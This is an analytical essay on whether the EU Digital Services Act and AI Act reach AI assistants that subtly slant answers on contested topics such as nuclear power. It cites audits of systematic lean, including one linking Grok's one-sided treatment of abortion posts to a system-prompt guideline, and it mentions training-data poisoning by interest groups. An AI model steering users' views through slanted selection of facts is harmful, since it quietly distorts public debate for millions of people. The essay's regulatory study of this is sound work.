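# Can Platform and AI Law Reach Gradual Persuasion by AI Assistants?

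## What cumulative slant is and which laws might reach it

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions and drafts text for the public. People ask it about medicines and tax forms, but also about immigration, abortion and energy policy, where informed people disagree. *Cumulative slant* is a small, consistent lean across many answers to such contested questions. Each answer is lawful, and any effect comes from all of them together. No single answer has to contain anything false, and someone who checked just one would probably find nothing to complain about.

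Legal scholars Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) use a broader term, "communication bias", in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*. It applies when a large language model systematically favours some social, cultural or political perspectives. A large language model is the software inside an assistant, which learns patterns from enormous amounts of existing writing and produces new text from them. Communication bias covers invented facts, one-sided selections of true facts, and claims that are neither true nor false. Cumulative slant excludes invented facts and requires repetition.

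Cumulative slant is easy to confuse with things that lawmakers already know how to handle. Illegal content, such as incitement to violence, breaks the law item by item, so an authority can order the removal of a specific item. Disinformation is false or misleading, so a fact-checker can rebut it, whereas a slanted answer may pass a fact-check. A paid political advertisement has a sponsor, and the law can require the advertisement to name them. A single persuasive conversation with an assistant might last ten minutes, and a researcher can measure whether the person's views changed between its start and end. Slant would change someone's views over months, if at all, through exchanges that nobody would describe as persuasion.

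### The nuclear-power example

Suppose a user asks whether their country should build new nuclear plants, and everything the assistant says in reply is true. It says that nuclear plants emit almost no carbon dioxide while running, supply power day and night, and cause few deaths per unit of electricity. It adds that Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel, and ends by saying that construction costs "remain a challenge".

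The same is true of the following answer. The Flamanville 3 reactor in France joined the grid in December 2024, twelve years late and several times over budget. Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Wind and solar farms take less time to build. The answer ends with the concession that nuclear power "is also low-carbon".

The two answers differ mostly in which facts they include. One mentions Flamanville but not Finland, and the other does the reverse. Order matters too, because readers who stop after two sentences will get opposite impressions from the two answers. Answers can also differ in their adjectives, such as whether a cost is "challenging" or "ruinous", and in whether they rebut objections, leave them unanswered or omit them.

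This could be spread over a year of ordinary use. The same person asks why the electricity bill went up, wants a summary of a news story about a plant closure, gets help with a child's school essay on climate change, and has the assistant draft a letter to a member of parliament. The benefits of nuclear power might come first in six out of ten of these texts, where an even-handed assistant would put them first in five. One user could not detect that difference, and the company's other users, who may number in the millions, would get the same slight tilt.

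The figure "five out of ten" depends on a *baseline*, the standard against which the lean is measured, and choosing one is hard. It could be, for example, an even split between the two sides or the balance of expert opinion. Where the evidence mostly supports one side, an even split would itself be a slant. None of the EU laws discussed below sets a baseline for assistants.

The letter to the member of parliament is a less obvious case than the direct question, because the user supplies the opinion and the assistant supplies only the wording. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording alone can slant a text. They gave nine language models from five families human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics, including nuclear energy, and told the models to preserve the original voice and meaning. The rewritten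 texts still drifted in consistent directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. Automatic classifiers scored the drift, and human readers might score it differently. But the task is close to what assistants routinely do, and it doesn't involve any unlawful sentences.

### Where a slant comes from

Slant can arise without anyone intending it. A model's *training data* is the text it learns from, and if that text contains more arguments for one side, or better-written ones, the model's output tends to reproduce the imbalance. Tsirtsis and colleagues noticed that models from different companies lean in largely similar ways. They suggest that a possible reason is overlap in the internet text used to train them, though they did not test this.

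*Feedback* comes later, when people or other models rate sample answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters liked. If raters prefer a reassuring tone about technology, the assistant could become reassuring about nuclear reactors even if no one wrote an instruction about nuclear power. Kuenzler and Schmid point out that extra training meant to suppress some kinds of content can accidentally introduce new bias. They also allow that bias may be deliberate, coming from company decisions or from outside groups that try to plant their own material in the training data.

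The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Because it is plain text, a researcher who has a copy can delete a line and see how the output changes. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with Grok, the assistant that explains posts to readers on the social network X. They ran 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts through X's published prompt, five times each, and collected 1,170 one-sentence claims.

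When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. One guideline, which called for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives, accounted for the gap. Without it, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The audit covers one topic and old posts, and it does not establish that X had abortion in mind when it wrote this general guideline.

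That last uncertainty matters legally because some of the rules below depend on what a system's maker intended, while others apply regardless.

### Prohibitions and risk duties

Most of the argument concerns two EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, platforms and search engines. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Much of the dispute about slant depends on a difference in legal form that appears in both laws.

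A prohibition covers only the acts it describes. Article 5 of the AI Act bans, among other things, AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. To punish the maker of the assistant in the nuclear-power example under this ban, a regulator would have to prove every element of that description, however many people used the assistant.

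A risk duty instead leaves the answers lawful and regulates what the company does about their effects. Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the largest services must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from their design, functioning or use. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) quote the risk most relevant here, "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". They also restate the duty to respond with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

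In the case of nuclear power, a regulator could ask whether the company ever tested its answers about energy for a lean, what it found, and what it changed. The company might be in breach if it never tested them, even if every answer was true. If it found a lean and made a sensible attempt to reduce it, it might comply even though some of the lean remained.

So a risk duty is probably easier to trigger than a ban, but with milder consequences. It also relies heavily on the company, which makes the first assessment of itself. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* describes the framework as self-assessment by platforms, complemented by input from researchers and civil society, and calls its record in the recent Romanian, German and Polish elections sobering. Those cases concerned platforms, but a risk duty for assistants would have the same weakness.

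The table sets out the main EU provisions. Where it lists two figures for a fine, the higher one applies. Percentages are of worldwide annual turnover unless otherwise noted. The DSA and the AI Act use "systemic risk" differently. In the DSA it covers the society-wide risks listed in Article 34(1). In the AI Act it means a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most capable models.

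| Provision | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Illegal content needed? | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 16 (notice and action) | Hosting services | A notice about illegal content | Yes | National coordinators; Commission for the largest services | 6% | Yes |
| DSA, Articles 34–35 (risk duty) | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Systemic risk (DSA), including to civic discourse and elections | No | Mainly the Commission | 6% | Yes; for ChatGPT from January 2027 |
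| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) (prohibition) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Manipulative or deceptive technique that distorts decisions, with significant harm likely | No | AI Office or national authorities | €35 million or 7% | Yes, since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 55 (risk duty) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risk (AI Act) | No | AI Office | €15 million or 3% | Yes, since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
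| AI Act, Article 50 (disclosure) | Providers and deployers | Chatbots and AI-generated content | No | AI Office or national authorities | €15 million or 3% | Yes, since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Annex III, point 8(b) (high-risk rules) | Providers and deployers | A system intended to influence elections or voting | No | AI Office or national authorities | €15 million or 3% | No; from 2 December 2027 |
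| Political advertising regulation (2024/900) | Sponsors, advertising services, publishers | A political message placed for payment or as part of a campaign | No | National authorities | 6% | Yes, since October 2025 |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders | A practice that distorts a consumer's buying decisions | No | National authorities and courts | In cross-border cases, a ceiling of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | Yes |

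The DSA's 6% ceiling comes from Article 74, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, and applies only to intentional or negligent breaches. The 7% ceiling that Kuenzler and Schmid give for the AI Act applies to prohibited practices; most other breaches carry the lower figure. The date for ChatGPT follows from the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the 31 August 2026 announcement that brought ChatGPT under the strictest DSA duties as a very large online search engine.

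Only one of the rules in the table requires illegal content, so it is not a complete defence that each answer about nuclear power is lawful. The other rules' conditions are harder to meet. Advertising law generally requires a payment or a campaign, and consumer law requires a purchase or something like one; a free answer about reactors usually involves neither. Article 50 can require a company to disclose that a machine wrote the text, but this does not tell the reader how the text is slanted.

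Laws outside the EU appear to have similar gaps. The United States has no general equivalent of the DSA's risk duty, although the Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive commercial practices. Britain requires broadcasters to show "due impartiality" on political controversies, but the rule covers licensed broadcasting services, not AI assistants.

### The 2026 amendment to the AI Act

Anything written about the AI Act before the summer of 2026 may contain wrong dates. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and made three changes to the Act that are relevant here. One of them only clears up a possible misunderstanding.

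The biggest change is a delay to the Act's high-risk chapter, which imposes risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight requirements on systems with certain listed uses, including systems intended to influence elections. The chapter was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but the date is now 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the chapter starts to apply to them generally stay outside it until their makers significantly change the design. This may not exempt an assistant for long, because companies rebuild their assistants often.

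The delay affects only the AI Act's high-risk chapter. The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Tsirtsis and colleagues' description of the Act as "not yet in force" is therefore accurate only for the high-risk chapter.

The amendment also added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Neither concerns persuasion, and the amendment left the wording of the ban on manipulation unchanged.

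The amendment could matter most for assistants through its changes to enforcement. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now has exclusive competence over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over systems that are, or are part of, a designated very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT falls into both categories. A newspaper that builds its own chatbot on another company's model would normally remain under its national authority. The Office can demand information, inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, accept binding commitments and impose fines, with further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply.

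Under Recital 32 of the amendment, "the first point of entry" for AI in designated services is the DSA's own cycle of risk assessment, mitigation and audit. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. A recital guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself, but a complaint about how ChatGPT's search function answers questions on nuclear power would most naturally start under the DSA.

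### Three views

Opinion is divided on whether present law covers slant. One view is that it does. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) read the designation as confirmation that the DSA can cover kinds of service that did not exist when legislators drafted it, though they do not claim that this settles whether it covers slant.

Another view is that new duties are needed. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that the biases they measured are problematic and "still legal", and Kuenzler and Schmid argue that the existing frameworks were not designed with citizens' worldviews and voting decisions in mind.

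The remaining view is that the law should stay out, because a state that polices slant in lawful answers has to decide what counts as neutral. The DSA already faces a similar objection. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* describes an EU report written partly to rebut accusations that European regulators hamper free speech. The report's defence is that the DSA does not involve rulings on individual posts, and that over-moderation by companies can itself damage civic discourse.

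## The view that the Digital Services Act already covers it

The argument that current law already covers cumulative slant rests mainly on the DSA's risk duty. If ChatGPT consistently leans one way on contested questions with more than a hundred million users in the EU, that looks like the kind of society-wide effect the duty describes. Most of this argument fits the text of the law, but it is weakest for answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web, because the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the duty as a search engine.

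### What Article 34 requires

Article 34(1), in the European Union's official text, sorts systemic risks into four groups:

- (a) the dissemination of illegal content;
- (b) negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information, media pluralism, privacy, non-discrimination and consumer protection;
- (c) negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
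- (d) negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

Media pluralism falls under point (b) and civic discourse under point (c). Two of the commentaries discussed below misnumber these points, so citations of them need checking.

Point (a) is the only one that requires illegal content or mentions dissemination. The others concern negative effects, however they come about, so nobody would have to show that an assistant's slanted answer had spread. This matters because an assistant writes each answer for one person and has no feed or followers.

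Point (c) fits the nuclear-power example best, since citizens argue about whether to build reactors and parliaments vote on it. Point (b) offers another route because it refers to Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects media pluralism and the freedom to hold opinions and receive information. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that OpenAI should therefore assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of publishers. Such an assessment might catch an assistant that took most of its facts about reactors from one newspaper. But an assistant could cite twenty newspapers equally often and still present the benefits of nuclear power first, so checking for media pluralism would not catch every slant.

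Article 34(2) lists five factors that a company must consider when it assesses these risks: its recommender systems and "any other relevant algorithmic system", its content moderation, its terms and conditions, its advertising systems and its data practices. An assistant's language model is clearly a relevant algorithmic system, so the assessment can cover training data, raters' feedback and the system prompt. The company must also consider deliberate manipulation from outside, such as an interest group planting favourable articles about nuclear reactors in the training data. It must consider differences between countries and languages too. An assistant could easily lean one way on nuclear power in French and the other way in German, given how differently France and Germany have treated it.

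Under Recital 84, companies should also focus on "information which is not illegal, but contributes to the systemic risks". The next sentence is less helpful to the argument, because it calls for "particular attention" to misleading or deceptive content, including disinformation, and the recital's later examples are fake accounts and bots. An answer that mentions Flamanville and leaves out Finland is misleading only in a loose sense. But the emphasis on misleading content does not exclude other lawful content, and the recital separately covers risks from the design of the service.

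Recital 79 gives this view more support, because it recognises that the largest services can strongly influence public opinion. It also suggests that companies consider how many people a risk could affect and how hard the damage would be to undo. Slant has only a slight effect on a single user, so any importance it has comes from the number of people affected.

Article 35(1) gives eleven examples of measures a company can take against a risk it has found. The ones suited to slanted answers are changing the design of the service, testing and adapting its algorithms, and giving users more information. None of these involves removing a lawful answer. The company must also consider how each measure affects fundamental rights, and recital 86 gives special weight to freedom of expression.

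### How ChatGPT came under the duty

Article 34 did not apply to ChatGPT until the Commission designated it on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had launched web search in October 2024, and in the six months to September 2025 the search function alone averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. The Commission still did not commit to designating it. According to TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Reuters that it would judge language models "case-by-case". By the time of the designation, OpenAI was reporting about 159.1 million monthly search users, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

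The difficult question was whether an assistant is a search engine. Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and may return the results "in any format". An intermediary service is roughly one that carries, stores or finds other people's information. The Commission's two-sentence public explanation appears in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The Commission said that ChatGPT can respond to prompts "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

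Mast (2026), a media regulation researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Germany, finds it defensible to classify ChatGPT as a search engine in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*. The words "in any format" do not limit the definition to services that return a list of links, and many people use ChatGPT the way they use Google. But Mast accepts the label only to the extent that a chatbot actually searches the web and uses the results in its answers. Lawmakers wrote the DSA with services that distribute other people's content in mind, and Mast thinks some of its provisions fit chatbots imperfectly.

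Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for the designation six months earlier, partly because the Commission had already looked past formal labels when deciding who counted as the "provider" of X. When the article was published, no court had applied Article 3(j) to generative AI, so the Commission's reading remains open to challenge. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both went to court over their own designations. OpenAI seems to have accepted this one, at least in part. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* quotes a spokesperson's statement that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA". The statement leaves open whether OpenAI thinks the rest of ChatGPT is in scope.

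OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, or until "by January 2027" according to the European Commission, and its first risk assessment is due by then. The Commission's announcement lists elections, fundamental rights and public security among the risks to assess but omits civic discourse, perhaps only to keep the press release short. The list is illustrative, and Article 34(1)(c) still applies in full.

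### Answers without a web search

ChatGPT often determines automatically whether to search the web. If the user in the nuclear-power example asks whether their country should build new plants, ChatGPT might look up recent news and cite it. For the child's essay or the letter to the member of parliament, it would probably rely on what the model learned in training. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a 2025 figure that 46 percent of ChatGPT queries use search. If that is roughly right, more than half of ChatGPT's answers are written without search, and it is disputed whether the Act covers those answers.

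On the narrow reading, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers only ChatGPT's search function. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* relays Politico's reporting that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Recital 15 of the DSA supports this reading, since it limits the rules to the covered services when a company also offers others.

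The Commission has also limited designations before. The strictest rules apply to WhatsApp's public channels but not its private messages, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves closer to decision on ChatGPT oversight*. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that Snapchat's designation likewise covers its social network but not its messaging service. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, told Politico that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and that the strictest duties don't cover risks from the chatbot itself. She objected to this and asked the Commission to clarify how existing rules cover those risks.

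If the narrow reading is right, the DSA covers answers based on a search but not answers from the model's memory. That is the wrong way round for addressing slant, because a sceptical reader can usually check a search-based answer through its links, while answers from memory usually have none.

Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a system related to search, because Article 34(1) covers risks from the design or functioning of a service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". They argue that even if chat is not covered, an assessment of the search function still has to look at the model, because the quality of a search answer depends on how OpenAI trained the model and how the model selects and ranks information.

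The fallback is probably the safer argument. The same model can write both kinds of answer. If raters' feedback has made it favour reactors, the lean is likely to show up in both, and a test of search answers would find it. Retraining the model would then reduce the lean everywhere. A company that wanted to do the minimum could still correct only the search answers, for example with an instruction that applies whenever the model searches.

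The WhatsApp precedent may also not apply to ChatGPT. Under recital 14, private messages fall outside the DSA's definition of a platform because they pass between a limited number of people whom the sender chooses. A conversation with an assistant does not fit that description, and ChatGPT has no clear division between a public part and a private one, since search and chat share a text box. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini observes that OpenAI's search figures triggered the designation but that the Commission designated simply "ChatGPT". He regards the scope of the designation as an open question.

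Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that the whole of ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform. They think it clearly meets the definition of a search engine when it searches the web. They argue that it does the same job for the user even without searching, because training has compressed much of the internet into the model, which retrieves information from there on request. They add that ChatGPT is a hosting service, which stores information for its users, because it keeps their prompts and conversation histories. It also lets paying users build and publish "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and documents. On this view, OpenAI must assess the risks of both a search engine and a platform.

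The hosting half of the argument is of limited use for slant, because slant is in the model's outputs, and Lorente and Gardhouse concede that those outputs do not meet the definition of hosting. Hosting would matter if, for example, an anti-nuclear group published a custom GPT that answered questions about energy. For ordinary answers, the argument depends on treating the model's memory as a kind of search. That is a stretch, because the definition requires searches of, in principle, all websites, and a model that answers from memory doesn't visit any.

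Lorente and Gardhouse quote in support recital 119 of the AI Act, which describes a chatbot that searches websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and writes a single answer from both. This is good evidence that the Digital Services Act covers mixed answers, because it would be odd if OpenAI could exclude the sentences that came from existing knowledge. But the recital covers chatbots only "to the extent" that they search, which favors the opposing view when the chatbot did not search.

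A more radical objection is that an assistant is not an intermediary at all. Lorente and Gardhouse discuss a 2023 paper by the legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who argued that people who use a generative model request information and can hardly be said to provide it. The model produces the text, so the company has no user content to host. Hacker and colleagues also relied on *L'Oréal v eBay*, a 2011 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice under which an online marketplace can lose a host's legal protection if it stops being neutral, for instance by promoting users' offers. A company whose model writes the whole text is even less neutral. Bassini similarly doubts that an assistant fits the search-engine label, because the law treats search engines as neutral towards content made by others, and most of an assistant's output does not appear to be made by others.

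Recital 18 suggests a partial reply. It withholds the DSA's liability exemptions when the provider of an intermediary service supplied the information itself. That rule would be pointless if supplying information automatically stopped a company from being an intermediary. So OpenAI could be responsible for what its model writes and still owe the risk duty. This reply does not help, though, if ChatGPT does no intermediary work when it answers from its training alone.

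The table applies the three readings that place ChatGPT at least partly in scope. Its entries are inferences, because none of these authors discusses the example.

| Use of ChatGPT | Search function only | Related systems (Vermeulen and Lemoine) | Hybrid service (Lorente and Gardhouse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about new nuclear plants, with a web search | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same question, from the model's memory | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
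| Letter to a member of parliament, without a search | Not covered | Probably covered | Unclear, because drafting is not much like searching |
| Published custom GPT about energy, without a search | Not covered | Unclear | Covered, as a platform feature |

The Commission could settle some of this by publishing its decision, which it had not done when Mast wrote on 2 September. The Next Web expects the first formal request for information to OpenAI to show how broadly the Commission reads it.

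### Other assistants and other duties

ChatGPT was the first chatbot that the Commission designated in its own right. Mast expects chatbots with similar search functions to follow once they pass the user threshold. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* also expects this, and advises companies with such features to begin their assessments early. A standalone assistant has no duty under Article 34 until the Commission designates it, however slanted its answers are.

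The position is different for an assistant inside a service that the Commission has already designated. In October 2025 the Commission indicated that the DSA could cover large models this way, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. Google Search and Microsoft Bing, both designated search engines, include AI-written summaries in their results, and X, a designated platform, has Grok built into it. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* contrasted ChatGPT with Grok, saying that if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, "the conclusion would have been different".

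On this view, X would already have to assess Grok's uneven treatment of pro-choice and pro-life posts, which Tsirtsis and colleagues measured. Oddly, if the same model gave the same answers in a separate app that had not itself been designated, the provider might not have to assess them.

Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine also leaves out some DSA duties that apply only to online platforms. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and Article 28 requires them to protect minors. Article 25 seems most relevant to slant, but it is aimed at things like misleading buttons and might not cover the wording of an answer. An explanation of why some facts come first would be more useful, but Article 27 requires OpenAI to provide one only if some part of ChatGPT counts as a platform.

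The DSA requires some of the largest services to offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling, but Bassini asks in Il Sole 24 Ore when a chatbot can be said to have a recommender system. This could matter for slant, because an assistant that remembers its user might emphasise the benefits of reactors to one person and the costs to another. A test that averages across users could miss both slants because they cancel out.

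### The nuclear-power example under the DSA

Suppose that ChatGPT is the assistant that puts the benefits of nuclear power first in six out of ten texts, and that the DSA covers at least its search answers.

No provision requires the first assessment to test answers about nuclear power specifically, so OpenAI would have to decide that energy belongs among the contested topics. It could then put the same questions to the model many times, in several languages, and count how often each fact comes first. Mast notes that chatbot developers already run laboratory experiments of this kind, but thinks the assessment should also examine how people in the EU use the service. Much of the slant in the example appears in texts about electricity bills and school essays, and a list of direct questions about nuclear policy would miss it.

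OpenAI would next have to judge how serious the lean is. If one in a hundred of its 159.1 million EU search users asks one question that touches on nuclear power each month, ChatGPT gives about 1.6 million such answers. If 60 percent of them put benefits first instead of 50 percent, about 160,000 more answers a month open with benefits than should. This count does not measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

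The assessment also covers advertising. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation, and that OpenAI says they are separate from the answers and do not influence them. If an energy company bought space beside answers about electricity bills, OpenAI would have to consider the advertisement and the answers together. Under Article 39, it would also have to list the advertisement, and who paid for it, in a public archive.

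OpenAI might then mitigate the risk by changing the instructions for its raters, adding a line to the system prompt about presenting the main considerations on both sides, or showing a short notice under answers on contested policy. A line in the system prompt is quick to add but can create new distortions on other topics, and users may ignore a notice. OpenAI would also have to pick its own baseline, since Article 35 sets none.

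OpenAI must also appoint compliance officers, independent of its operations, to make sure it identifies and reports all Article 34 risks. It must pay for an outside audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the preceding year, and its fee may not depend on the result. Its opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After either of the last two, OpenAI has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The auditor can also record that it was unable to examine something, but must explain why.

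The Commission receives the assessment once OpenAI has completed it, but OpenAI does not have to publish the results until three months after it receives the audit report. If the first audit takes until January 2028, the results might not appear until that spring, possibly with confidential passages removed.

If the Commission is dissatisfied, it can ask for more information or open an investigation. A test conducted only in English would be easy to challenge, because Article 34(2) requires attention to regional and linguistic differences. But as Mast points out, nothing happens automatically, even if OpenAI misses its deadline. According to Verfassungsblog, an investigation usually takes 18 to 24 months, including preliminary findings and a right to be heard. A case opened in the summer of 2027 could therefore end in the first half of 2029.

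By that time OpenAI would probably have replaced the model. Slaughter and May expect frequent updates to make AI products harder to assess than older kinds of service. It is unclear whether a new model with the same interface counts as a new feature that requires a fresh assessment before launch. If it does not, a lean that appeared in February could go unexamined until the next annual assessment.

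### Is "civic discourse" too vague?

Even if the DSA covers every answer, its duty might be too vague to enforce. The DSA does not define civic discourse. Recital 82, which ought to explain the term, is a single sentence that more or less repeats Article 34(1)(c). By contrast, recital 83, on health and well-being, mentions coordinated disinformation campaigns and addictive interfaces. The Commission has issued guidelines on elections, but these are less useful for everyday questions, such as those about electricity bills, in a year without an election.

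*Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*, from the European civil-liberties network Liberties, is one attempt to fill the gap. It starts from the characteristics that civic discourse needs in a well-functioning democracy and derives the risks from them. One obvious characteristic would be regular exposure to opposing arguments, which a company could test for. But the proposal is not binding, so OpenAI could choose a different list of characteristics.

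Deciding which effects are negative is also hard. Persuading people with true statements is a normal part of public debate. A user who learns that nuclear plants cause few deaths per unit of electricity, and becomes more favourable to them, has arguably been well served. Lorente and Gardhouse worry instead that people will lose the habit of comparing sources and weighing dissent, because an assistant gives one coherent answer where a search engine gives many links. This concern is plausible, but it applies equally to an assistant with no slant.

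An account that starts from the uniformity of slant would fit it better. Newspapers are slanted too, but in different directions, and their readers can switch. If one assistant gives millions of people the same slant, and none of them can see it, the errors do not cancel out. Even this account assumes that the slant changes what people think, which critics can fairly call unproven for small slants over long periods.

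The reply to the critics is that Article 34(1)(c) covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so the Commission would not have to prove that slanted answers had moved public opinion on nuclear power. OpenAI has to consider how probable and how severe an effect is, and under recital 90 it should use the best available scientific insights. Published experiments show that language models lean in consistent directions, and OpenAI knows how many people use its service. It would struggle to defend an assessment that ignored this risk as diligent.

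The reply is much weaker against a company that has investigated the risk. Article 35 requires measures against the specific risks the company has identified. Suppose OpenAI measures the tilt, publishes the figure and concludes, with reasons, that its effect on public debate is negligible. The Commission would have to show that this judgement was careless or wrong, and the vagueness of "civic discourse" and the lack of causal evidence would make that difficult. A court reviewing a large fine would probably want a clearer standard than Article 34 provides.

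## The view that the AI Act's duties on the largest models cover it

The AI Act's duties on the most capable general-purpose models apply to the model behind ChatGPT whether it searches the web for recent news, drafts a school essay from memory or runs inside a newspaper's own chatbot. This breadth makes the duties an attractive way to address cumulative slant. But the Act's definition of systemic risk, and the code of practice that most of the large developers follow, focus on what unusually capable models can do, and a model doesn't need unusual capabilities to lean slightly to one side.

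### Which models and which risks

Under Article 51, the stricter duties apply to a model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has these if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria that include test results and numbers of users.

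CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this category, so the best-known assistants were in scope from the start. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but probably few assistants still run on models that old.

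Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The first two duties are the most relevant to slant. Incident reporting suits events with a clear beginning, end and victim, and a year of slightly slanted answers about energy has none of these.

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable negative effects on, for example, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on the model. A lean in a model with millions of users and thousands of business customers could plausibly meet the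 last two conditions, but the first is much harder to meet.

Recital 110 is broader. Its examples of systemic risk include "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes", and it separately mentions harmful bias and the facilitation of disinformation. The words about democratic processes don't require false content, so they could cover true but one-sided answers about reactors. But a recital cannot remove a condition that Article 3(65) sets.

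### The code and its signatories

The Act leaves open how a company should assess these risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides the detail. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign it can show they comply with the Act by following it.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms, and the safety chapter is unlikely to apply to them. The chapter's drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would owe the systemic-risk duties. Meta did not sign, but if its models qualify, Article 55 still binds it and it must show compliance another way.

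xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety chapter. That is the relevant chapter here, and its text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that includes the system prompt and the principles the model should follow. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced Grok's uneven treatment of abortion posts to a single guideline in a system prompt, so this kind of disclosure could be useful.

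The chapter covers models and not the products built on them, which complicates this view because the prompt that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested belongs to a feature of X. Signatories must still consider the software around the model as far as they can reasonably foresee it and monitor the model inside their own products, so a company could hardly ignore a lean just because it came from the prompt.

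### From scenario to release decision

Each signatory writes a general framework for managing systemic risk and applies it to each new model, starting by identifying the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, drawing on a list of examples that includes risks to democratic processes and to freedom of expression and information. The company could assess slant as harmful manipulation or as one of these other risks.

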